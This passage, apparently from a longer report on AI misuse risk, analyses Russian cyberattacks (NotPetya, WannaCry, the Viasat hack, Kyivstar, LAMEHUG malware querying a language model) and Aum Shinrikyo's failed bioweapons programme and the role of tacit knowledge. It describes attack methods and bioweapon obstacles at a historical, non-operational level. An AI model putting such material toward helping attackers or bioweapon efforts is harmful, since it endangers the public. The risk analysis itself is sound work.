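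A White House assessment put the worldwide damage at about $10 billion. Maschmeyer writes that the attack reduced Ukraine's 2017 economic output by about 0.5%, but he cites a news article from July 8 of that year, so this must be an early projection. Ukraine's economy was worth about $112 billion, so a 0.5% loss would be about $560 million. If both estimates are even roughly right, most of the damage occurred outside Ukraine, Sandworm's target.

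Recovery was much harder than after the blackouts because firms could not restore service with manual switches and had to rebuild their computers. Maersk's chairman later said the Danish shipping company had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days.

NotPetya was fast, did enormous damage and needed no large force to run it, so it refutes any claim that cyber operations cannot do great harm. Maschmeyer argues that it still fits the trilemma, because Sandworm gained speed and scale by giving up control. He cites ESET's conclusion that the attackers had "underestimated the malware's spreading capabilities". ESET inferred this from the code and the way it spread, and Russia may simply have accepted the risk. Either way, the United States imposed sanctions and later indicted six GRU officers, while Ukraine continued to move toward the European Union. Of the five operations Maschmeyer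 studied, he credits only NotPetya with a measurable strategic effect, and he thinks even that effect was largely accidental.

The table gives his ratings of all five. He rates intensity partly by what the attackers were trying to do, which is why the 2016 attack gets the highest severity rating.

| Operation | Preparation | Number of targets | Severity for each target | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
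| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Low | High | Victim restored its systems within 20 hours |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | High | High | Power back within 6 hours |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | High | Highest | Attempt at damage failed; power back within 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Highest | Medium | Spread worldwide |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Low | Low | Little unintended spread |

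BadRabbit, which Sandworm released four months after NotPetya, is the best evidence for the trade-off between control and effect. It used largely the same code, but Sandworm made the encryption reversible and had victims install the malware by clicking on a fake software update. The group gained more control, but BadRabbit reached only about 200 targets and had far less effect than NotPetya. The comparison is imperfect because a fake update on a website may simply be a worse way to get in than a trusted accounting program.

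Maschmeyer concludes that cyber operations have limited value to states. Jason Healey objected in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* (2022) that this assessment ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer replied in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (2022) that cyber operations become less effective as an actor's goals become more important and urgent. His argument gives little reassurance about attackers with looser goals. An extortionist who will take money from anybody doesn't need to choose victims precisely, and someone who wants only destruction may not mind where it happens. Maschmeyer himself names ransomware as an exception to the trilemma, but sets it aside because it matters little in competition between states. Ransomware matters a great deal in estimating harm from AI misuse, and NotPetya's $10 billion in damage counts as harm whether or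 not it helped Russia.

### WannaCry and a borrowed exploit

Six weeks before NotPetya, a program called WannaCry had achieved this kind of reach, although its makers had not developed the hardest part themselves. The US National Security Agency had found a flaw in Microsoft Windows and built an exploit, a tool for breaking in through such a flaw. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit. WannaCry's makers combined it with ransomware and released the result on May 12. Within days it had infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and British hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

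In Horowitz's terms, the NSA had supplied the money and organizational capital needed to find and build such an exploit, and North Korea benefited without supplying either. Sandworm, which was far more skilled, used the same leaked exploit to help NotPetya spread.

WannaCry's makers had even less control than Sandworm did. Their program checked a web address before it ran and stopped if it got a response. A security researcher who noticed that nobody owned the address registered it, which halted most new infections the same day. The attackers collected around $140,000 in ransom, a tiny sum compared with the disruption they caused.

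The exploit also worked only on computers without Microsoft's patch, which had been available since March. WannaCry's reach therefore depended on both the quality of the exploit and how slowly organizations installed updates. A leaked exploit becomes less useful as more organizations install the patch, but an AI model that can find new flaws could keep supplying replacements.

### Whether automation could relax the trilemma

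One objection to Maschmeyer's trilemma is that it mainly reflects the limits of human labor. In 2015, Sandworm's operators had to learn three companies' control systems, and several had to operate the breakers at the same time. If software could do this work, an attacker could study many targets at once and still check each step. Better testing might also have caught the address mistake in 2016. Maschmeyer conceded in 2021 that AI could improve control over large operations by helping attackers map networks and direct their malware, but he expected the trilemma to persist because defenders would use AI to detect intrusions.

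Some of the limits have little to do with labor. Every additional computer an attacker enters gives the defenders another chance to notice, whether a person or software is doing the work. Automation can also make an intruder easier to notice. In December 2016, as Slowik describes, the attackers used a script to try one stolen password on more than 100 machines in quick succession, which an alert defender could have spotted. Faster work by the attackers also would not have stopped Ukrainian engineers from operating the substations by hand.

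NotPetya already spread automatically, which removed the labor limit on scale but made control worse. To relax the trilemma, software would also have to exercise judgment, for example by recognizing that a computer belongs to a Danish shipping company and leaving it alone. AI agents might be able to do this.

Maschmeyer says that an operation scoring high on speed, intensity and control would count against his theory, as would attackers improving on all three at once. To show that automation caused such a result, researchers would have to compare similarly skilled attackers with and without it on similar targets. They could measure control as he does, by whether the victim discovers the attack early, whether the intended effect occurs, how long recovery takes and how much damage falls on others.

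A cyber range could support such a test if it had live defenders, operators who can switch to manual control, and neighboring networks that the attacker is supposed to spare. The quick break-ins at the undefended Zero Energy range are evidence of speed, but not of whether an attacker could confine the damage to a chosen victim. Real-world evidence would be a group that disables several utilities after weeks of preparation instead of months, keeps them down for days and harms nobody else. Maschmeyer's theory allows for one such attack by luck, but several by different groups would be hard to reconcile with it.

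## Russia's wartime cyber campaign against Ukraine since 2022

When Russia massed troops on Ukraine's borders in late 2021, many Western analysts expected a war to open with a crippling cyberattack. Two RAND Corporation analysts predicted in The Hill's *Expect 'shock and awe' if Russia invades Ukraine* that Russia would use massive cyber and electronic warfare, along with long-range missiles, to break Ukraine's defenses or its will to fight. Some commentators thought hacking alone might achieve Russia's aims. Russia had already caused two blackouts in Ukraine and released NotPetya there, and a full-scale war would give it far more reason to launch such attacks again.

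Maschmeyer and fellow political scientist Nadiya Kostyuk disagreed in *There Is No Cyber 'Shock and Awe'*, published in War on the Rocks about two weeks before the invasion. They had compared thousands of cyber and military operations from 2014 to 2016 and found no significant correlation between the two. They expected cyber operations to bring Russia marginal gains at best, because the same hackers would be attacking the same kinds of targets with the same skills as before, and they asked why Russia would go to the expense of mobilizing an army if hacking worked so well. The main danger, in their view, was an attack that accidentally spread beyond Ukraine.

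### The Viasat hack

Jason Healey had predicted that the invasion would probably open with cyberattacks, and it did. On February 24, 2022, about an hour before Russian troops crossed the border, hackers disrupted KA-SAT, a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat. Ukraine's military and police were among its customers.

According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), the hackers got in through a misconfigured VPN appliance, a device that lets staff connect to a company's network from outside. They moved through the network to the part that engineers use to manage customers' modems and sent legitimate management commands to many modems at once. The commands overwrote data in the modems' memory, so the modems could no longer connect. Meanwhile, a flood of malicious traffic from modems inside Ukraine made it hard for other modems to stay online.

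Most of the active modems in Ukraine on that part of the network went down, along with tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. The German company Enercon reported that the outage affected the operation of 5,800 wind turbines, according to Google's *Fog of War* (2023). A factory reset would have repaired the modems, but Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacements. The American and British governments blamed Russia and said it had wanted to disrupt Ukrainian command and control.

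Nobody has established whether the Viasat hack helped Russia's assault on Kyiv. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cyber official, first spoke of a "really huge loss in communications", but later said that the military used Viasat only as a backup and that its landlines had kept working. Ukrainian commanders who defended Kyiv, however, remembered losing contact with front-line soldiers in the opening days. They blamed jamming, in which an enemy drowns out radio signals. The hack may still have contributed, because soldiers in the middle of a battle might not know whether jamming or hacking had cut a link, and a backup matters most when the main links are failing.

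### The opening wave of wipers

Russian hackers had also used wipers against hundreds of Ukrainian computer systems the day before the invasion. Jon Bateman's *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine* (2022) compiles counts of these attacks from several sources. Microsoft found that destructive attacks struck 22 organizations in the first week of the war. Attacks fell to about three a week over the next five weeks and to one a week by mid-April. Microsoft saw almost none in August and September, then a small spike in October.

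Mandiant, a security company that Google owns, counted attacks instead of victims and found a similar pattern, with five destructive attacks in the first week and only one between June and September.

The hackers also ran out of new destructive malware. Microsoft identified four new programs in the first week of the war and none between early April and late June. Mandiant saw none from May to October.

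Google reports that Mandiant saw more destructive cyberattacks in Ukraine in the first four months of 2022 than in the previous eight years, but judges that they probably had less impact than Russia's earlier attacks there. According to Microsoft, wiper malware permanently destroyed files on hundreds of systems in dozens of organizations but had only "limited operational impact". Few victims have said publicly what they lost or how they coped.

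### Bateman's comparison of hacking with missiles

Bateman, who worked at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examined what Russia's hackers contributed to the war as a whole. He divided their work into intelligence collection and cyber fires, which are operations meant to disrupt, destroy or manipulate data or systems. He mostly left out website defacements and attacks that flood a site with traffic, because they are easy to carry out and do little harm.

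He judged operations by their effects, since outsiders can rarely establish what the hackers intended. He relied on public reports, looked for independent confirmation, and trusted factual descriptions of an intrusion more than a company's opinion of its importance. He also made the large assumption that undetected operations were not vastly more effective than the known ones. He had some evidence for this. Researchers documented how badly Russian jamming affected Ukraine's drones, even though Ukraine would have liked to hide it, and Ukraine would probably have struggled to hide many successful cyberattacks on its weapons too.

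The table gives the main results of his comparison. All dates are in 2022.

| Target | Cyber fires | Missiles, artillery and jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and vehicles | No publicly known disruption | 400 tanks and 700 artillery systems lost by June, by Ukraine's count |
| Military communications | One disruption, the Viasat hack | Repeated jamming, at times severe |
| Telecommunications providers | 5 disruptions by May 1 | 21 disruptions by May 1, some from wartime money problems |
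| Electricity | Two failed attempts and no known outage by early November | Blackouts affecting up to millions of people |
| Targets in general | About 50 organizations hit by late June | 3,654 missile strikes by late June |

Bateman concluded that cyber fires had added almost nothing to Russia's firepower after the first weeks. He also considered whether they had done anything that missiles couldn't. A cyberattack can be reversible or deniable, or can spread through many systems at once. But Russia soon stopped trying to limit the damage it did, nobody believed its denials, and no malware since the invasion had spread as NotPetya did.

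A missile strike and a wiper attack are very different events, so the numbers give only a rough sense of scale. They also apply to an army that had thousands of missiles. For a criminal gang without missiles, hacking may be the only way to shut down a power company or a hospital, so Bateman's comparison is of little use for estimating how much harm the gang could do.

He found that spying probably took up more of the hackers' time than sabotage. In the first four months of the war, Ukraine's cyber agency counted 242 information-gathering operations and 56 that made systems unavailable, though it put another 498 in ambiguous categories.

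The spying also seems to have brought little military benefit. Microsoft pointed out that Russian hackers entered a government network in the city of Vinnytsia two days before eight cruise missiles hit the local airport. Bateman replied that the airport's military use was public knowledge and its control towers were visible in satellite images. Field researchers found that Russian artillery located its targets mainly with drones, and they saw no sign that hacked phones or computers had guided it.

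Bateman's central finding is that cyberattacks would have had to be extremely frequent or remarkably effective to affect a war of this size. Russia could apparently keep up the necessary pace for weeks at most.

### Why the campaign faded

Bateman reviewed 25 explanations that officials, companies and researchers had proposed for why Russia's cyber operations weren't more useful, and rated six as highly important. Two are about Russia's cyber forces, which were too small for the war and slow to replace the tools and access they used up. The other four are Ukraine's decentralized networks, the move of government data to foreign cloud servers, help from security companies, and Starlink. He thought the operations might not have been much more useful even if several of these factors had been reversed. Sherman (2025) likewise warns against choosing a single cause in *Confronting Russia’s Cyber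 Power*.

There is evidence that Russia's capacity for cyberattacks was limited. A wiper attack reveals the break-in, so defenders look for the way in and close it. According to Google, Russian hackers used access they had gained months earlier for the opening attacks, then often lost it as the victims recovered. They had to break in again, and often attacked soon after regaining access. According to Bateman, Mandiant saw them turn to cruder methods and make more mistakes, and Zhora said in October that their attacks had become opportunistic.

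Russia also had many of its hackers working against other countries. Between late February and June, 36% of the Russian activity that Microsoft tracked against known targets was outside Ukraine. Bateman doubted that focusing entirely on Ukraine would have changed much, because even two or three times as many attacks would have been few for such a large war.

The decline in the quality of Russia's cyberattacks is better evidence that it ran short of capacity than the drop in their number. Commanders may have wanted fewer cyberattacks once the war was being fought mainly with artillery. But if the hackers had been holding back by choice, they would have had time to prepare more carefully, and their later attacks should have been better than the first ones.

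In *Cyber Operations in Ukraine*, Gavin Wilde (2022) looks for the cause in Russia's institutions. Its Information Operations Troops, the nearest equivalent to the US military's Cyber Command, were only six to eight years old and seem to have worked mainly on counterpropaganda. The best hackers belonged to the GRU and the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. Both agencies had spent years on subversion and had little practice in supporting troops. Knowing a target's network well is a form of tacit knowledge, and Wilde argues that an intelligence service can't easily pass it on to a military unit.

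The services were also rivals. After the 2016 hacks of the US Democratic National Committee, Russia arrested several FSB officers for treason, ostensibly because they had exposed the GRU to Western contacts. Sherman notes that the GRU and the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, had both broken into the committee's network that year, perhaps without knowing about each other.

Bateman points out that Russia's cyberattacks were most numerous and best coordinated around the day of the invasion. This counts against Wilde's further suggestion that excessive secrecy about the invasion kept the hackers from performing well in its first days, which Russian doctrine treats as decisive. If the hackers had lacked warning, they should have done better as they caught up.

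The institutional explanation is more convincing for spying. The FSB's unit for Ukraine grew fivefold between 2019 and 2021, Russia recruited hundreds of informants, and a firm close to the FSB polled Ukrainians about whether they would resist. Russia still badly misjudged how hard Ukraine would fight. More stolen data would hardly have helped leaders who ignored or misread what they already had. This fits Horowitz's view that an organization must change to use a new capability. However, outsiders know about decisions inside the Russian services largely through leaks and inference.

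Ukraine's defenses had also improved since 2017. The United States and other governments had paid for training and equipment, and one large Ukrainian telecommunications company expanded its security staff by about two-thirds between 2015 and 2022. Bateman notes that Russia caused three exceptionally damaging incidents between 2015 and 2017 but none comparable between 2018 and the invasion.

Foreign help increased sharply once the war began. Amazon and other companies helped Ukraine move government data to servers abroad. A cruise missile reportedly damaged a government data center early in the war, which showed why the move was needed, but the move may have barely begun by then. It took months, so it can't explain why the first wipers did so little damage. Microsoft said its machine-learning software had recognized and stopped some attacks before any person knew about them. By May 2022, around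 150,000 Ukrainians were using Starlink each day, less than 1% of the population but including many front-line units.

The clearest defensive success was against Industroyer2, an updated version of the malware that had cut off power in Kyiv in 2016. Sandworm had been inside a regional utility's network since February 2022 or earlier, and on April 8 it tried to cut the power. Zhora said the attackers had hoped to black out 1.5 to 2 million people. CERT-UA (Ukraine's computer emergency response team) and ESET found the malware and stopped it. An early Ukrainian document said that nine substations had briefly gone offline, but Zhora called this a mistake.

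Some researchers think Russia didn't need cyberattacks because missiles could destroy the same targets more reliably. As Sherman reports, Kostyuk and Erik Gartzke argue that Russia was fighting for territory, which only troops can take and hold. This probably explains why commanders didn't give hacking a higher priority. But Russia was still trying to cause blackouts by hacking in April, after six weeks of missile strikes, and that attack failed because defenders stopped it.

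These explanations have different implications for AI. It might solve a shortage of skilled hackers and fresh malware, but it would do much less to help leaders who ignore their own intelligence reports.

### Cattler and Black's dissent

David Cattler and Daniel Black, two NATO intelligence officials, thought most outside analysts had misread the evidence. In an April 2022 *Foreign Affairs* article, they called cyber operations Russia's "biggest military success to date" in the war.

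Cattler and Black based this view on the scale of the attacks and the choice of targets. On the day of the invasion, they wrote, Russia successfully used more destructive malware than all other cyber powers combined typically use in a year. The attacks disabled computers in government, the military, emergency services and border control, and the Viasat hack cut communications. They argued that the attacks suited a "thunder run", a fast advance meant to create confusion and win before Ukraine could organize its defense. The plan failed, but they blamed the army and the planners.

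They also argued that Russia's cyber units were better prepared than the rest of its forces. A hacker who enters a network to spy can later use the same access to destroy it, so these units are always preparing for war and need little warning. Russian ground troops, by contrast, went into Ukraine badly prepared.

Cattler and Black suggested that there had been no large blackout because Russia expected to win quickly and needed Ukraine's electricity and phone networks for its own troops. They expected Russia to show less restraint as the war went on. They added that defenders had prevented some damage, since American cyber teams had stopped further attacks from disrupting the railways that carried supplies and refugees.

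Cattler and Black are right that a badly run invasion can waste good hacking, and that analysts were unrealistic to expect hacking alone to defeat Ukraine. Their claim that Russia was holding back is weaker. Bateman found that Russia made no visible effort to spare telecommunications from physical attack, and Russia tried to black out a whole region in April. Destructive cyberattacks also became rarer over the following months, when Cattler and Black expected the restraint to end. Their claim that these attacks were Russia's biggest success is also doubtful, because Russian troops had already captured Kherson, a provincial capital.

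### Different yardsticks

Part of the disagreement comes from what people count as success. The American research organization CNA (2023) found that commentators had used phrases as strong as "game changer" and "world's first full-scale cyberwar". Bateman observed that skeptics often asked whether hackers had paralyzed the country, while their opponents pointed to any sign that hackers and troops were working together. The skeptic Ciaran Martin wrote that hacking might influence the war at the margins but wouldn't decide it. Cattler and Black reached nearly the same conclusion, writing that no single domain decides a war.

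On March 11, 2022, Russian hackers used destructive malware against a government agency in the city of Dnipro, on the same day as Russia's first major airstrikes there. The timing suggests coordination, so the attack could count as a success, but Bateman estimates that at most it erased the agency's data and delayed the emergency services enough to contribute to one death. The strikes may have been preparation for a ground assault, but the assault never came, so the cyberattack had no strategic effect.

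Even the evidence that Russia coordinated its cyber and military operations depends on how coordination is measured. Microsoft reported that heavy cyber activity often coincided with heavy fighting in the first weeks of the invasion. Bateman counted 15 provinces where the levels of cyber activity and fighting matched and nine where they did not. If half the provinces had ranked high in cyber activity and half had ranked high in fighting, about 12 would have matched by chance.

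CSIS's *Cyber Operations during the Russo-Ukrainian War* identified 47 Russian cyber incidents between November 29, 2021, and May 9, 2022. Documented intrusions rose by 75% from the pre-war record, but their average severity, rated from 0 to 10 (mass deaths), fell. CSIS also found a significant drop in operations meant to degrade systems, which seems to contradict Mandiant's finding that destructive attacks had surged.

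The Mandiant and CSIS findings probably differ because of what each counted. Mandiant counted destructive attacks it saw while helping victims, whereas CSIS classified publicly attributed incidents by their apparent purpose. Average severity can also fall because investigators record many more minor incidents, even if the number of serious ones stays the same.

### The October 2022 blackout, Kyivstar and Poland

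Bateman wrote in December 2022 that hackers had caused no known power cuts since the invasion. In November 2023, Mandiant disclosed that Sandworm had caused one on October 10, 2022. The group had been inside a Ukrainian utility's network since June or earlier and had reached the system that controls substations. It used the utility's own control software to open circuit breakers, cutting power while Russian missiles were hitting infrastructure across the country. Two days later, it wiped computers in the utility's office network.

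Mandiant estimated that Sandworm might have developed the tool for opening the breakers in as little as two months. That is much faster than it prepared for the 2015 blackout, partly because the group used software the utility already had. Mandiant didn't say how many people lost power or for how long, and it couldn't establish whether Sandworm had timed the attack to coincide with the missile strikes. The missiles caused far more disruption that day than the blackout did.

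A much larger success came on December 12, 2023, when hackers disabled Kyivstar, Ukraine's biggest mobile operator, which had about 24 million subscribers. Phone and internet service failed across the country, some air-raid sirens stopped working, and people queued to buy SIM cards from rival companies. Kyivstar took about a week to restore service. Its parent company expected to lose around $95 million in revenue, largely because Kyivstar gave customers free service as compensation.

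Illia Vitiuk, who headed the Ukrainian security service's cyber department, blamed Sandworm for the attack. He said the hackers had been in Kyivstar's network since at least May 2023 and had wiped thousands of virtual servers and computers. The attack followed long preparation and hit an unusually vulnerable target. Ukraine's internet has many providers, so losing one does limited damage, but all of Kyivstar's customers depended on the same core systems. Kyivstar also had no manual switches like those that had ended the earlier blackouts, so it had to rebuild its systems before it could restore service.

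Even so, Vitiuk said the attack had little effect on the military, which didn't depend on commercial operators. The harm fell mainly on civilians.

On December 29, 2025, hackers attacked more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland and a heating plant that serves almost half a million customers. They damaged control equipment at the wind and solar farms, and the operators lost remote contact with it, but the farms kept generating electricity. At the heating plant, security software blocked the hackers' data-wiping malware, and the heat stayed on.

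Poland's computer emergency response team found that some sites used default passwords and lacked two-factor authentication, so breaking in did not require exceptional skill. Specialists disagree about who was responsible. ESET attributed the wiper to Sandworm with medium confidence, while the Polish team linked the attack to a group that Western governments associate with the FSB. The hackers achieved a technical effect at dozens of sites but did not cut power, because turbines and solar panels can run without instructions from a control room.

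Attacks appear to have become more common but less severe, according to Ukraine's own figures. CERT-UA handled 4,315 incidents in 2024, up from 2,541 in 2023, and 3,018 in the first half of 2025. It rated only three incidents as critical in the first half of 2024, compared with 31 in the previous six months. The incident totals are a poor measure of harm because they include many phishing attempts and infections that defenders caught early, and because they rise when CERT-UA monitors more networks.

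Google Cloud judges that Sandworm's repeated use of disruptive tools in Russia's campaign has probably made it easier for other states and groups to build similar programs.

### AI in Russian malware

Russian hackers have also begun to use AI against Ukraine. In July 2025, CERT-UA described a program called LAMEHUG, which attackers had emailed to Ukrainian officials from a hacked government account. CERT-UA linked it with moderate confidence to APT28, a GRU hacking group. The program sent prompts to Qwen, a Chinese language model hosted online, and ran the commands that Qwen generated. These commands gathered information about the computer and copied documents. Google later called this the first time it had seen malware query a language model in a live operation.

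The technique was new, but the task, listing a computer's settings and copying its files, takes only a few lines of ordinary code. Having a model write the commands may help malware evade software that looks for known code, since the commands can vary. But it also makes the malware depend on an outside service that can cut off access, and it gives defenders unusual traffic to look for.

CERT-UA's parent agency reported in October 2025 that Russian hackers were using AI to write malware as well as phishing messages, citing a file-stealing script that showed signs of AI authorship. Neither CERT-UA nor its parent agency attributed a major outage or a military loss to this malware. The malware is evidence that Russian hackers adopted AI quickly, but not that AI made their attacks more damaging. Criminals and other states have used AI more extensively since then.

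### Secrecy and interested sources

Almost everything known about this campaign comes from organizations with a stake in how it looks. Ukraine wants to appear resilient to maintain morale at home and support from allies. Microsoft and Google sell security products and benefit when the threat seems serious but stoppable with those products. Viasat had reason to play down the damage to its network. Their accounts sometimes conflict. The head of Ukraine's cyber agency claimed in July 2022 that no attack in the previous four months had destroyed any database, while Microsoft described permanently destroyed files in dozens of organizations.

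Some information about cyberattacks comes out late or not at all. Bateman cites a report in *The Economist* that Russian hackers had penetrated and disrupted unspecified Ukrainian military networks or equipment, and that Ukraine had kept the evidence quiet. The public learned that a cyberattack had caused a blackout in October 2022 only 13 months after it happened. At the time, anyone who lost power would naturally have blamed the missile strikes.

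A cyberattack that left millions of people without electricity for days would be hard to hide, so we can be fairly confident that Russia has not managed one in Ukraine. The value of its spying is far less certain, because successful spying leaves no visible damage and the victim may never find out. A stolen document could have affected a battle or a negotiation without anyone outside Russia knowing.

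We also can't use Ukraine's experience to estimate how often a skilled group that tries to disable a utility will succeed. Defenders report some of the attacks they stop, and large successful attacks, such as the one on Kyivstar, become public. But nobody outside the Russian services knows how many operations the hackers abandoned because they couldn't get in or couldn't find anything worth destroying.

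## Aum Shinrikyo and the difficulty of making biological weapons

Private groups have tried to use biological weapons far less often than hackers have attacked networks, so there are few cases to learn from. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, made the largest known attempt. It spent years trying to kill people with bacteria and toxins but apparently harmed nobody with them. It then killed about 20 people with the nerve agent sarin. Rosenau wrote in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (2001) that no other group had tried to kill on a large scale with biological agents.

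Shoko Asahara founded Aum as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, and a US Senate subcommittee put its resources at more than $1 billion. Other estimates go as low as $300 million, which is still a large sum for a terrorist group. Aum was also young and eager to experiment, so it seemed to have both the money and the flexibility that make up adoption capacity in Horowitz's theory.

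The sect gradually turned violent. In 1989 its members killed a follower who wanted to leave, then a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and baby son. In 1990 Aum spent millions of dollars campaigning in a parliamentary election and won hardly any votes. Asahara, who had been predicting an apocalypse for years, then ordered his followers to produce botulinum toxin, a poison made by bacteria.

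### The failed biological attacks

In the spring of 1990, Aum Shinrikyo members drove trucks around Tokyo and sprayed what they believed was botulinum toxin. Their targets included two US naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace. Nobody fell ill, and the police didn't notice.

That autumn the police arrested three of Aum's leaders for land fraud. The leaders wrongly took this as a sign of a coming raid on their weapons sites, and the sect dismantled its facilities. It resumed work in 1992, when members also traveled to Congo hoping to acquire the Ebola virus, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*. In 1993 they released what they hoped was anthrax, first from the roof of an Aum building in a residential neighborhood and later from a truck. Neighbors complained about the smell. The police took samples, but nobody tested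 them until after the subway attack two years later. Another attempt with botulinum toxin in 1993 also failed.

Bleek thinks the sect most likely never had a dangerous form of either agent. Even with one, he argues, it would probably have failed to produce enough, protect its own members or spread it effectively. Since several obstacles would each have been enough to stop Aum, we can't tell from this case how much difference removing one of them would have made.

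### Sarin in Matsumoto and Tokyo

On June 27, 1994, Aum Shinrikyo members released sarin in Matsumoto. Seven people died within a short time, and about 500 went to hospital. On March 20, 1995, members released sarin on five Tokyo subway trains. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo* gives 12 deaths, while the World Religions and Spirituality Project counts 13. About 6,000 people sought medical care, but one count of the injured is only 1,039. The gap is probably because many of those who sought care were frightened and had not been poisoned.

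Aum's chemical weapons were unreliable. A glossary published with Bleek's article lists 12 chemical attacks between 1990 and 1995, and only the two in Matsumoto and Tokyo caused mass casualties. Still, the sect killed people with sarin within about a year of making it in 1993, whereas its biological program had killed nobody three years after its first attack.

Aum's chemical and biological programs had the same leader, the same money and much the same culture. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary who led the most detailed study of Aum's weapons, attributed their different results mainly to the skills each required. He said a trained chemist could follow a recipe, whereas growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel". Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), which reported his remarks, adds that Aum could buy the equipment and materials for its chemical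 program on the open market. Aum also had a capable chemist, Masami Tsuchiya, while the head of its biological program, Seiichi Endo, had trained as a virologist but was working with bacteria.

### How Aum was run

Danzig, Sageman and colleagues interviewed former leaders of the sect, some of them on death row. *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012) uses the interviews to reconstruct how the sect tried to make its weapons and what difficulties it ran into. It describes a hierarchy in which many top leaders worked on the weapons themselves.

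Secrecy made mistakes harder to catch. About a dozen members of the inner circle planned the attacks and carried them out themselves, even driving the trucks. Ordinary members staffed the production sites, often without knowing what they were making, so they couldn't point out errors. The leaders also couldn't easily consult outside specialists.

Global Security Newswire reports that Aum's members often exaggerated their progress to please Asahara. There were clear signs that the botulinum program had failed. Tests on mice showed no toxic effect, and a member who fell into a production tank and nearly drowned showed no symptoms of poisoning. The sect sprayed the liquid around Tokyo anyway. Asahara eventually suspected that the Americans had exaggerated the danger of biological weapons to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

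An AI model could have given Endo the confidential second opinion he lacked. It might have recognized his mistakes and suggested a better approach, which is a serious concern because secrecy would no longer cut a group off from expert advice. But Aum used its product despite having evidence that it didn't work, so better advice would have helped only if Endo had been willing to report bad news and Asahara had been willing to hear it.

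Bad management alone can't explain why the sect's biological program failed, because the chemists worked for the same leader and still produced sarin. It probably did more damage in the biological program, where the work depended more on practical skill and the people in charge had less of it.

### Tacit knowledge

The skill Danzig had in mind is a form of tacit knowledge. The chemist Michael Polanyi developed the idea in mid-20th-century Britain to explain how scientists work, according to *Tacit Knowledge as Factor*, a study of nuclear proliferation on the CIA's website. Riding a bicycle is the usual example. A book can explain how to balance, but a reader who has never ridden will still fall off.

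Laboratory work depends on many small judgments of this kind. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* argues that people in improvised laboratories often wouldn't realize what knowledge they lacked. Their experiments would fail, and it might take them weeks to find out why, if they ever did. In an established laboratory, a colleague might recognize the problem at a glance.

In *Barriers to bioweapons*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) extends the argument from individuals to organizations. She studied past weapons programs and concluded that a program can have the right information and experts and still fail. In her view, the outcome depends heavily on how managers organize the work and whether people can learn from each other. Team members need to stay together long enough to build shared skill, and specialists in different stages of the work need to talk to each other. Secret programs tend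 to divide people into compartments so that no one can reveal too much, which also keeps them from sharing what they have learned.

She argues that acquiring a pathogen and a well-equipped laboratory is the easier part of making a biological weapon, contrary to the common view that materials are the main obstacle. George Mason University (2024), where she teaches, summarizes her view that even thorough knowledge of the peaceful uses of biological agents doesn't easily turn into the ability to make weapons.

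### The Soviet program

The Soviet biological weapons program had none of Aum's shortages. It employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites and continued in secret for years after the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. Even so, the program lost know-how when work moved from one site to another.

The best-known case followed a 1979 anthrax leak from a military plant in Sverdlovsk that killed more than 60 people. Soviet authorities moved production to a new plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The new plant had written instructions, but it also needed experienced people from the older sites. Even with their help, it took years to get the process working. The staff had to adapt what they knew to different equipment and a different workforce.

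In *Barriers to bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2014) titles her chapter on the Soviet program "failed integration". Secrecy kept institutes from knowing about each other's work, and scientists who developed an agent often had little contact with the people who had to produce it. Her chapter on the American program, which ran from 1943 to 1969, is titled "scientific progress, operational failure".

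These cases show that money and trained staff don't guarantee quick results. They are weaker evidence that tacit knowledge can stop a determined actor, because the Soviet Union eventually built working weapons, and the Sverdlovsk accident proved that its anthrax could kill. Poor organization slowed the Soviet program and made it more expensive, but a superpower had time and money to spare. A small group hiding from the police might run out of both.

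Comparing armies with terrorists is also imperfect because armies wanted large stocks of weapons that would work reliably in war. A group that wants to frighten a city may need much less. In 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated restaurant salad bars in Oregon with salmonella and made 751 people ill, though nobody died. They had far less money than Aum and a far more modest aim.

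The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army biodefense laboratory who had worked with anthrax for many years, though some scientists have questioned the evidence against him. If the FBI was right, one person with the necessary skill and access carried out a deadly anthrax attack, which Aum failed to do despite its wealth and thousands of members. That would support Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's emphasis on skill over money but weaken the idea that an attacker needs a well-managed team.

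### The case that the barrier is overstated

*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a 2025 RAND paper by Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey, argues that safety assessments have relied too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. Brent and McKelvey think people can put much of the necessary know-how into words, and that AI models can pass it on. Scientists have written detailed accounts of difficult procedures, and people without formal training have sometimes carried out complicated technical work from written sources.

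Anders Behring Breivik, who had no formal training in explosives, made a bomb on a rented farm and killed eight people with it in Oslo in 2011 before shooting 69 others. His case shows that a determined amateur can accomplish more than experts might expect, but he was working with chemicals. Danzig's study found that Aum managed the chemistry but failed at the biology, so Breivik's success tells us little about whether an amateur could work with living organisms.

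Brent and McKelvey also examined the advice that three models from 2024 gave on a demanding virology task and judged it accurate enough to guide a user. This is more direct evidence, and current models are much better. But they did not test whether a novice could follow the advice in a laboratory.

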